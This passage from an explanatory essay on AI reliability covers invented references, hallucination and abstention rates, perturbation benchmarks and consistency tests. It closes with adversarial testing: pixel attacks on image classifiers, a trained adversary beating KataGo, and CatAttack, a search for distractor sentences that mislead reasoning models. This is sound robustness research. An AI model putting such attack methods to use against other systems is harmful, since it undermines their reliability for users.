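Human checks caught few of the invented references. An estimated 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85% of the invented references were still there. A physician could be expected to spot what was missing from MYCIN's advice on cholera, but authors often ask a model for references because they don't know the literature. Researchers whose papers contained invented references had published much less than those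 who wrote comparable papers.

### How errors can multiply while models improve

Zhao and colleagues stress that invented references kept increasing despite the arrival of reasoning models and web search, with no sign of levelling off. This does not show that the models failed to improve. The number of invented references in print is the product of three quantities:

references people take from models × share that are invented × share that nobody catches

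Suppose researchers take 100,000 references from models in one year, and 20% of them, or 20,000, are invented. Two years later they take a million, and 5%, or 50,000, are invented. Each reference is now a quarter as likely to be false, but there are 2.5 times as many false ones. If people have also stopped checking because the models are usually right, even more of the false ones will reach print.

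The audit cannot separate how often models get a reference wrong from how many references people ask them for. The steepest rise it found began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may reflect new search and research tools that collect citations automatically. If they are right, tools that make each reference more reliable could also have increased the number of false ones by making references so easy to request.

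Models can invent references at a high rate even if few invented references appear in papers. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they gave. If models invented 20% and nobody checked them, models would need to have supplied only about 2% of arXiv's references to produce the 0.39% excess. The audit is good evidence of harm to the scientific literature, but testing whether models are improving requires asking older and newer models the same questions.

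### Models that abstain more

In the newest AA-Omniscience results, models differ much more in abstention than in knowledge. Before Google released Gemini 4, the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Google's new model, compared with 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

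Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October. Version 1.1 drops questions that had become too easy or were public, adds new ones, and corrects others that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It has 3,000 questions, all of them private, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

The change shows how much a rate depends on the questions. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly moved, from 51% to 50%. One possible reason for the difference is that a cautious model still answers when it is sure, and the grader counts its correct answer as false if the answer key is wrong. A few such questions would affect the rate much more for a model with few real errors than for one with many. Rates from the two versions cannot be treated as a single trend.

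Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on the new version in late October, and Google opened it to the public on 10 November (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). The figures below are per 100 questions and are taken or calculated from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The "neither" column combines abstentions with partially correct answers.

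| Model, version 1.1 | Right | False | Neither | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | about 2 | about 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | about 5 | about 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | about 22 | about 10 | about 70% |

Argon must have got its low rate by abstaining mainly on questions it would have got wrong. About 96% of the answers it gave were right. If it had abstained at random, it could have answered about 96% of the whole set correctly, but the most accurate model in the test got only 68%.

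This caution probably led Argon to withhold some correct answers. On the older question set, it got 50% right, five points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much weaker model overall. Compared with GPT-6 Astra on the same questions, Argon gave 13 fewer right answers per 100 and about 11 fewer false ones, so the two had almost the same index. If the index subtracted three points for each false answer instead of one, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6. For someone who checks every answer anyway, Astra's extra right answers would outweigh its extra false ones.

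The increase in false answers that comes with more right answers varies. Per 100 questions, Carbon gave ten more right answers than Argon and two or three more false ones.

Developers differ widely in how far they have gone in this direction, and scale does not seem to be the main reason. On the original questions, Google's rate fell from about 85% for Gemini 3 Pro to 15% for Argon in ten months. OpenAI's rate fell from 81% for GPT-5 to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Because Astra also answered far more questions correctly, the number of false answers fell by a larger proportion, from about 49 per 100 questions to 19. Anthropic's most accurate model in the table has the highest rate, although its small Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower rates a year earlier. Command A+ has the third-lowest rate on the new version, 14%, but is not among the leaders in overall ability.

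Language models are therefore not inherently unaware of their limits. At least on short factual questions, some now recognise most of the questions they can't answer. Others still give a false answer at least half the time when they don't answer correctly, even though they are instructed that admitting ignorance is better.

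## Testing whether small changes to a problem break the answer

Researchers use perturbation tests to measure sensitivity to small changes. They take problems with known answers, change something that should not make the problems harder, and compare scores before and after the change.

Suppose a problem reads, "Mia buys 4 apples at 30 cents each and pays with a 2-euro coin. How much change does she get?" The answer is 80 cents. A researcher can rename Mia, have her buy five apples, mention the coin before the apples, format the problem as a list, or add that two of the apples are green. Changing the name or number exposes a model that has memorised the problem. Changing the order or layout exposes one that depends on the form of the text, and adding the detail about green apples exposes one that uses every number in its calculation. The researcher makes many such pairs, asks each version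 several times, and counts how many answers change from right to wrong and how many change from wrong to right.

### Reading a fall in the score

A model can score lower on altered problems because the original questions were in its training text and inflated its first score, not because the alteration confused it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) classifies 13.8% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, as contaminated. Superficial changes to the questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The paper treats this as evidence that part of the models' success came from familiar wording. That is plausible, but legal questions often depend on exact wording, so some of the altered ones may also have been harder.

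One way to check for contamination is to test a model on problems written after its training data ended. For *PUZZLING-BENCH* (2026), Sharma, Li and colleagues collected 23,777 dated puzzles from a website where hobbyists set puzzles for one another. Of these, 254 were newer than the training data of six of the nine models they tested. They call this check useful but not decisive, because the difficulty of the puzzles may also have changed over time.

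It is hard to change a problem without also changing its difficulty. If Mia's apples cost 37 cents instead of 30, the method is the same but the multiplication is slightly harder. A fall in the score may then come from the harder arithmetic rather than from the unfamiliar version of the problem.

Scores also change when the prompt stays the same. Sharma and colleagues ran two models twice on more than 200 puzzles, using identical prompts and a setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of tokens. Accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points between runs, but 9 to 13 puzzles went from right to wrong and 9 to 13 went from wrong to right.

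The flips give a rough measure of the noise. If *b* answers go from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right among *n* problems, the score falls by (*b* − *c*)/*n*. The standard error of that fall, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is about √(*b* + *c*)/*n*. With 11 flips each way on 210 puzzles, it is √22/210, or 2.2 percentage points. An alteration that appeared to lower a model's score by four points on this set could easily have had no effect. Someone looking for a puzzle that the model solved once and then failed could find about eleven without changing the wording of any puzzle.

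People make mistakes too, so a model's score should be compared with a human score, but few of these tests include one. ReliabilityBench is an exception. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) reports that 189 residents of the United States and Britain took it. Its 401 questions include simple sums, scrambled words and geography. Each question comes in 27 wordings, so researchers can compare a model's failures across wordings with how hard people find the question.

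### Altered word problems

The best-known perturbation test, now mainly of historical interest, is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and replaced the names and numbers with blanks. They filled the blanks in 50 different ways to make 50 tests of 100 questions each, then ran 25 models on them. Most models scored lower on average than on the original problems, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied between tests, with a gap between best and worst of more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The researchers suspected that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

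Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, objected that chance alone would produce much of this variation. If a model gets each question right with probability *p*, its score on *n* questions has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that is right 80% of the time on 100 questions, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. Among 50 such scores, the best and worst will typically be about four and a half standard deviations apart, or 18 points. The expected gap is smaller if the model nearly always gets some questions right and others wrong. Even so, gaps of 12 and 15 points are not evidence that the models were unusually erratic.

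The fall in the average is better evidence, but for most of the 25 models individually, it was also too small to distinguish from chance. The new problems tended to use larger numbers than the original ones, too. In the Apple paper's example, a child has 62 toys in the original problem, while the totals in the new versions start at 100.

The results on GSM-NoOp, a variant that adds an irrelevant clause to problems, are much harder to dismiss. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by about 32 points for GPT-4o, by 17.5 for o1-preview, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, and by more than 65 for the worst-affected model.

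Drops that large are far beyond chance, and the numbers needed for the answer had not become harder. Some of the added clauses might excuse the models' mistakes, because people who set problems usually mention things for a reason and a reader may look for a way to use them. But that doesn't excuse subtracting the five small kiwis, which still count towards the total. The Apple researchers did not give the test to people, so it isn't known how many pupils would have made the same mistake.

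### Changing the rules or the method

Zhaofeng Wu, Linlu Qiu and colleagues had already tried a more drastic change in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They kept the type of task but changed a rule behind it, such as the base used for addition. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89, but in base 9, which has no digit 9, it is 100. A model that has learned carrying as a general procedure should get both right.

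"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 familiar tasks with altered rules, including programming in a version of Python that counts positions from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. It also included easier questions to check that a model had understood the new rule. The models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones.

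Changing the number base ought to change the answer, so strictly speaking this does not test sensitivity to small changes. It is closer to Marcus's experiment with odd and even numbers, because the altered rule produces problems unlike those the model's training text usually contains. People who have added in base 10 since childhood will also be slower and make more mistakes in base 9, but most could get the sums right with a pencil and enough time. The models of 2023 seem to have learned something between a stock of familiar answers and a fully general procedure.

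*MATH-Perturb* (2025), by Huang, Guo and colleagues, deals with difficulty by making two altered versions of each problem. It uses 279 of the hardest questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The original method still works after a simple alteration but not after a hard one, though both changes look equally small.

As an invented example, suppose a problem asks for the smallest possible sum of two positive numbers whose product is 9. The sum is smallest when the numbers are equal, so the answer is 3 + 3 = 6. Changing the product to 16 is a simple alteration, and the same method gives 8. But if the problem asks for two positive *whole* numbers whose product is 12, the method fails, because equal numbers would give a sum of about 6.93, which no whole numbers can produce. The right answer is 7, from 3 and 4.

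Huang and colleagues tested 18 models. On the hard alterations, the score of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by 16.5 points and that of a reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash by 12.9. Scores generally fell much less on the simple alterations. Some of the hard versions are more difficult than the originals, so people's scores would have fallen somewhat too. The wrong answers are more telling than the drop in scores. Some models recognised the problem and carried out the original method correctly, without checking whether it still applied, when in fact it did not. Huang and colleagues regard this as a new form of memorisation.

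### Puzzles of increasing size

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple varied the size of four puzzles while keeping the rules fixed. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 15 need 32,767. The reasoning models solved small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write out less of their reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not help much.

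Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written with Anthropic's Claude. Lawsen later described it as a joke that had got out of hand, and parts of it were wrong, but two of its objections deserved an answer. The models had a limit on how much they could write, and full solutions for the largest towers would not fit within it. And in a puzzle about ferrying people across a river, the versions with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three had no solution, but the scoring still counted models as failing them.

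The unsolvable puzzles were clearly a mistake, but the output limit explains only some of the failures. If writing down a move takes about 10 tokens, a solution for 15 disks takes about 330,000, far over the limit of about 64,000. But a solution for 10 disks takes only about 10,000, and the models' scores were already close to zero with 10 disks. The limit also doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The same model could write out the 31 moves for five disks almost perfectly.

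A small error rate per move explains some of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, will complete all 1,023 moves only 0.999¹⁰²³, or 36%, of the time. At 99% per move, it will almost never finish. Lawsen also reported that models solved the puzzle with 15 disks when they could answer with a short program that prints the moves. This suggests they could state the procedure but not carry it out step by step for thousands of moves. An ordinary computer program can follow that many steps without slipping, but someone has to tell it which steps to follow.

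### Checking whether an item is in a list

The study most directly connected with expert systems is *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) by Hergert, Berend and colleagues. They observe that brittleness was a main criticism of expert systems, and that language models are also brittle, "but from different aspects". They tested this with the simplest problem they could think of, deciding whether an item belongs to a short list. An expert system would not get this wrong, because its inference engine compares facts with listed values in much this way whenever it applies a rule.

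They used 22 lists of four items. Ten were complete sets, such as the four card suits or the four compass points. The others contained related words (four fruits, for example), unrelated words, related numbers or unrelated numbers. They asked whether each list included each of its four items. They also removed an item and asked whether the remaining three included it. For the complete and related lists, they also asked about an item that was not on the list, such as whether the card suits include "North".

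A list in this sense has no order, so Hergert and colleagues asked every question with the items in every possible order, which made 3,024 questions. They wrote each one in 2,880 ways, a third in English and two-thirds as a few lines of Python, varying the brackets, the quotation marks, the choice between "item" and "element", and whether the list came before the question. Each of the seven models received 8,709,120 prompts, for a total of about 61 million. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling cannot explain why a model answered one version correctly and another incorrectly.

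| Model | Accuracy | Wrongly said "yes" to a removed item | Wrongly said "yes" to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.67% | 5.716% | 4.363% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.47% | 1.541% | 0.594% |
| Mistral 24B | 98.51% | 0.019% | 0.000% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 99.89% | 0.134% | 0.004% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 98.83% | 0.587% | 0.191% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.47% | 0.030% | 0.036% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.46% | 0.073% | 0.076% |

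The average accuracy was 98.6%, which still left more than 750,000 wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered that the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) does not contain "East", but got the same question wrong when Spades came before Clubs. Each model usually failed a few percent of the questions in at least one order, well above its overall error rate, so it could answer many of these questions correctly in other orders.

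The meaning of the words also affected the errors. Five of the seven models were more likely to wrongly accept an item that had been removed from the list than one that never belonged there. For example, they were more likely to say that Diamonds was in a list of the other three suits than to say that North was. The difference disappears in the two 70B models, where false acceptances of both kinds made up less than 5% of all errors. But in one group of English prompts, every model tended to make fewer mistakes when the words on a list were related.

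The models had different weaknesses, so no single fix would work for all of them. Some did better when the list came before the question, and others when it came after. Apart from the two 70B Llama models, their errors overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance. With a few phrasings, all seven models got perfect results on every question, but one of the two groups of English prompts contained no such phrasing.

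These results are strong evidence that the models had no fully reliable procedure for an elementary task, but weaker evidence about how current models perform in normal use. Hergert and colleagues told the models to answer with a single word, which prevented them from working through the list, and did not test the leading commercial systems. They also had no human scores, and suggest experiments with people as a next step. A person who answered thousands of these questions would certainly make mistakes, and meaning influences human reasoning as well, but it would be more surprising if swapping Clubs and Spades affected a person's answers.

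In this respect the models are almost the reverse of expert systems. MYCIN could check a list of organisms repeatedly without error and still recommend only tetracycline for a patient dying of fluid loss. A language model is quite likely to mention that the patient needs fluids, but these models misread a list of four words in about one case in 70.

### Separators, typos and rankings

Small changes in format matter when comparing models by their test scores, because whoever runs a test has to choose a format. Testers often put a few solved examples before the real question, separated by a character. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (2025), Su, Zhang and colleagues tried 30 such characters, including commas, hash signs and exclamation marks, and changed nothing else.

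On MMLU, scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. Su and colleagues could make any of the models they compared rank first by choosing the separator. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance should move a score by less than a point, and the objection to the 100-question tests in GSM-Symbolic doesn't apply here. A Llama model nearly nine times as large as the 8B model was more accurate, but its scores varied at least as much.

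For GPT-4o, the gap was 45.6 points, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". The question mark was an extreme case, as the model's average over the 30 characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. A score of 33% is little better than guessing among four options. The odd layout probably often stopped the model from treating the last question as the one to answer, rather than removing its knowledge of history and chemistry. Telling a model which separator to expect made it steadier and raised Qwen's MMLU score by 14.2 points, which supports this explanation.

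*Brittlebench* (2026), by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, covers a much wider range of changes that preserve the meaning. They added typing errors and stray spaces, put extra characters around the prompt, inserted personas or emotional phrases, and paraphrased the questions. A language model and human annotators checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the information needed for the answer. The table gives the average fall on six multiple-choice tests, in percentage points, for four of the eight models.

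| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added phrases | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The fall of about 21% in Romanou and colleagues' summary is for the weakest of these models, but typing errors and bad spacing lowered the two commercial models' scores about as much as the others'. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its normal performance may be better. Harmful word-level changes lowered Claude's score by an average of 2.79 points, and still by 2.38 points when it wrote out its working.

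These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the table reports the most harmful alteration in each category and each model answered each version only once. On a test with a few hundred questions, the worst of several equally harmless alterations will usually look harmful by chance. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that a single run cannot separate randomness in the model from the effect of the prompt.

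They also calculate a brittleness score, which is the share of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers that comes from differences between versions of the same question. The rest comes from some questions being harder than others. The score was about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones.

Suppose a model answers 25 questions in four versions each and makes one mistake in the 100 answers. The total variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The variance between versions is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for the question with the mistake and zero for the other 24, so the average is 0.0075. The model's brittleness score is therefore 0.0075/0.0099, or 76%, even though it is right 99% of the time. A model that gets most questions wrong would score zero if it failed the same ones in every version. The fall in accuracy is therefore a better guide to what a user will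 notice.

The ranking result is less open to this problem. A single alteration changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. Some of those swaps must have been between models with nearly equal scores, but a lead of a point or two on one format of a test is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### Easy questions and consistent answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published in November 2026, provides the most recent evidence on consistency. It contains 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

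The five best of the 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They solved every family when Kelly and colleagues counted the best of four tries. When they had to be right consistently, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

How to interpret the errors depends on how many right answers the consistency score requires. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that a model gets credit for a family only if it is right on four attempts at each of the four questions. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) also describes 16 right answers in a row. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would manage this only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the time, well below 85.8%. If the score required only four right answers, the figure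 would be 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, close enough to 85.8% that the errors would look like random slips.

The models were therefore far more consistent than they would have been if their errors were independent. With independent errors, even a model with 98% accuracy would get all 16 answers right in only 72% of families, which is below the score of the worst of the five models. The errors must be concentrated in relatively few families. In one run of 16 answers for each of the 136 families, an error rate of 3% means about 65 wrong answers. If these were distributed at random, about 52 families would contain at least one, but only about 19 did.

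This is a sign of systematic error, meaning that a model repeatedly gets particular questions wrong. But it does not get them wrong every time. A model that was always right on 86% of the families and right 79% of the time on the rest would get almost exactly the reported scores, and would nearly always solve each question at least once in four tries. MYCIN's advice on cholera, by contrast, would have been equally bad on every run.

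Whether errors are independent or concentrated affects how much a user gains by asking again. If errors were independent, asking three times and taking the majority answer would cut a 3% error rate to about 0.3%. With the errors concentrated as in this example, it would only cut the rate to about 1.6%.

The family score does not show whether a failure came from the changes to the problem or from variation between repeated tries. A family counts as failed if the model gets one version right every time and another wrong half the time, which would be sensitivity to small changes, but also if the model is equally inconsistent on all four versions.

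Kelly and colleagues also chose their questions in a way that raises the error rate. They kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Models should therefore make fewer errors on everyday easy questions than on the easy questions in this exam. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 432 of the 544 questions are private, so contamination is unlikely to have inflated the scores much.

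Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters got each original question right, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, lower than the five best models. People who miscount mugs once may well count them correctly the next time, but the raters did not answer each question 16 times, so there is no human counterpart to the consistency score.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, though only 58% of the questions include pictures. Rojas reports that 31% came from misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture, and 23% from miscounting objects. Extra reasoning before the answer helped much less with picture questions than with text questions. If the same split holds for the best models, non-visual errors made up about 0.8% of all their answers. These models still make mistakes on easy text questions, but anyone looking for mistakes on easy questions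 is now more likely to find them by using pictures than by changing a character's name.

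## Testing with inputs chosen to cause errors

Perturbation tests try only a few versions of each question, so a model that answers 9,999 of every 10,000 versions correctly will look almost perfect. Someone who tries 20,000 versions at random has an 86% chance of finding one that makes the model fail, and a search that learns from earlier attempts may find one much sooner. Researchers call an input found this way an adversarial input or adversarial example.

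Ordinary tests measure how a system does on average, and adversarial tests measure how badly it can do. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the difference in a formula. Let *L*(*x*, *y*) be the loss, the penalty a system incurs on an input *x* whose right answer is *y*. An ordinary test averages *L*(*x*, *y*) over many inputs. An adversarial test averages

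max *L*(*x* + δ, *y*), taken over every change δ in *S*

where *S* is the set of permitted changes.

Suppose *S* allows 1,000 versions of a question, and a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on 999 of them and 0.01 on the last. With the usual logarithmic loss, its average loss is about 0.015, but its largest loss is 4.6.

The result depends heavily on which changes *S* allows. For a photograph, *S* might allow changes to each pixel that are too small to see. For a mathematics problem, it might allow any extra sentence that leaves the answer the same. A search gives only a lower limit on how bad the worst case is, since a better search might find something worse.

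### Images that networks misread

This line of research began with image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would make the network give a particular wrong label. They succeeded with every picture they tried. The altered pictures looked unchanged to a person, but AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a set of them "ostrich".

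Using handwritten digits, the researchers compared changes found by the search with random noise. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and changes found by the search, with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, raised one small network's error rate from 0% to 100%. Random noise of size 0.1, almost twice as strong, caused no errors in the same network. Some of the altered pictures also caused errors in networks with other designs or networks trained on different pictures, so the cause was not just an accident of one training run.

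Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples lie in small pockets that random sampling rarely hits. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed them instead to the networks' linear behaviour. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and someone changes every pixel by 0.01. If each change has the same sign as its pixel's weight, the total moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.01, a hundredth as much. This explanation fits the earlier finding that linear classifiers with no hidden layers also failed.

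In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that the weights point in strange directions because networks rely on patterns that people cannot see. These patterns help to identify new pictures, but tiny changes to a picture can reverse them.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They might, for example, alter a picture of a dog very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then label it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, choosing the new labels at random, so nearly all the pictures looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The slight alterations must have carried information about what real cats look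 like, or the new network could not have learned to recognise them.

The experiment shows that such patterns exist, but not that they cause every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that another researcher had built adversarial examples that did not use them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues objected that the patterns were useful mainly when the network learns from labelled pictures. With methods that learn from unlabelled pictures, the fragile patterns were of little use, while the patterns people can see still worked well. Li and colleagues therefore considered the fragile ones closer to shortcuts. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) treats the question as partly philosophical, since a pattern that predicts labels well might still be an artefact of how the pictures were made.

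On either account, the network has learned something that worked on its training data, but its answer is wrong when judged by what people see. Marcus had conceded something similar about his network that answered every odd number with an even one.

In adversarial training, developers search for altered versions of a network's training examples and train it on the worst ones they find. Mądry and colleagues' best network for handwritten digits stayed above 89% accuracy against their strongest attacks, but accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set fell to 46%. Both results apply only to pixel changes within the small limits the researchers set.

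### Beating a superhuman Go program

Adversarial examples may have worked only because the networks were not good enough yet. The best test of this explanation comes from the board game Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human player.

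In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary network to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but had no access to the network's parameters. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it started winning.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

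The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program and got a different adversary. The new one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it. It won 95.7% of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits and 97.3% against the original. More search helped KataGo, but at 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

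The adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. Yet KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones. These estimates therefore gave no warning that KataGo had misjudged the position.

People can also use the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author whom the paper describes as a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, even beating it after giving it nine free stones. A human professional with that advantage would be practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the same strategy against several other leading programs.

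KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. The updated program beat the original adversary, but after more training the adversary won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was later versions of KataGo with more of this practice. For another, they ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. They also built a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's design was to blame. Newly trained adversaries beat all three:

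| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from hand-picked positions | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from hand-picked positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. The other adversaries in the table used variations on the ring. These variations look almost the same to a person, and it is easy to teach a beginner to avoid them, but KataGo did not generalise well from one to the next.

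The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096 visits, where the original KataGo had lost nearly every game. Defending against one known adversary took little compute, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical. So far, each repair has protected against known attacks but left others possible, as the comparison with expert systems would predict. Some of the new attacks have taken more compute to find or worked less often.

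These experiments show that a system can be very good on average and still fail badly on some inputs. They are weaker evidence about how language models behave in ordinary use, because most people who ask a language model a question want the right answer, whereas a Go opponent can spend many moves steering the game towards a trap.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Nobody can invisibly change every word of a text, so researchers usually search for words to add or replace. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) did this with a model that answered questions about tables. Adding irrelevant phrases built from words the model gave too much weight cut its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Similar phrases built from words it gave little weight cut its accuracy only to 27.1%. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), a single added phrase could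 mislead a reading-comprehension model on many questions, and some of these phrases also misled models not used in the search.

The best-known example with reasoning models is CatAttack, from Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*. Searching for such inputs directly on a reasoning model is slow and expensive, so they used a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3. They started with 1,618 mathematics problems that V3 had solved. GPT-4o suggested text to add to each problem, and a third model checked whether V3's answer was now wrong. Within 20 attempts per problem, they found additions that made V3 answer 574 of the problems incorrectly. DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, also gave wrong answers to 114 of those altered problems.

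Some alterations had changed the problem itself. When people checked the ones that had worked on R1, only about 60% kept the original meaning. From these, Rajeev and colleagues took three sentences that they could add to any problem:

- a piece of general advice about saving at least 20% of one's earnings
- the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives
- a misleading question, such as whether the answer could be around 175

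In one problem, a coin is flipped 12 times and the first two flips are heads. The probability of at least 10 heads in total is 7/128, but a model answered 7/32 when a remark about cats was added to the problem.

Rajeev and colleagues then tried the three sentences on 225 problems and reported that R1's error rate tripled, from 1.5% to 4.5%. But they counted a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gave the model three chances to fail. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single attempt and errors are independent, three attempts at the unaltered problem would produce at least one error 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4%, of the time. The same calculation for a smaller model trained on R1's outputs gives 8.2%, close to its reported rate of 8.0%. Errors on the same problem are probably not independent, so the sentences may still have had some effect, but the tripling greatly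 overstates it.

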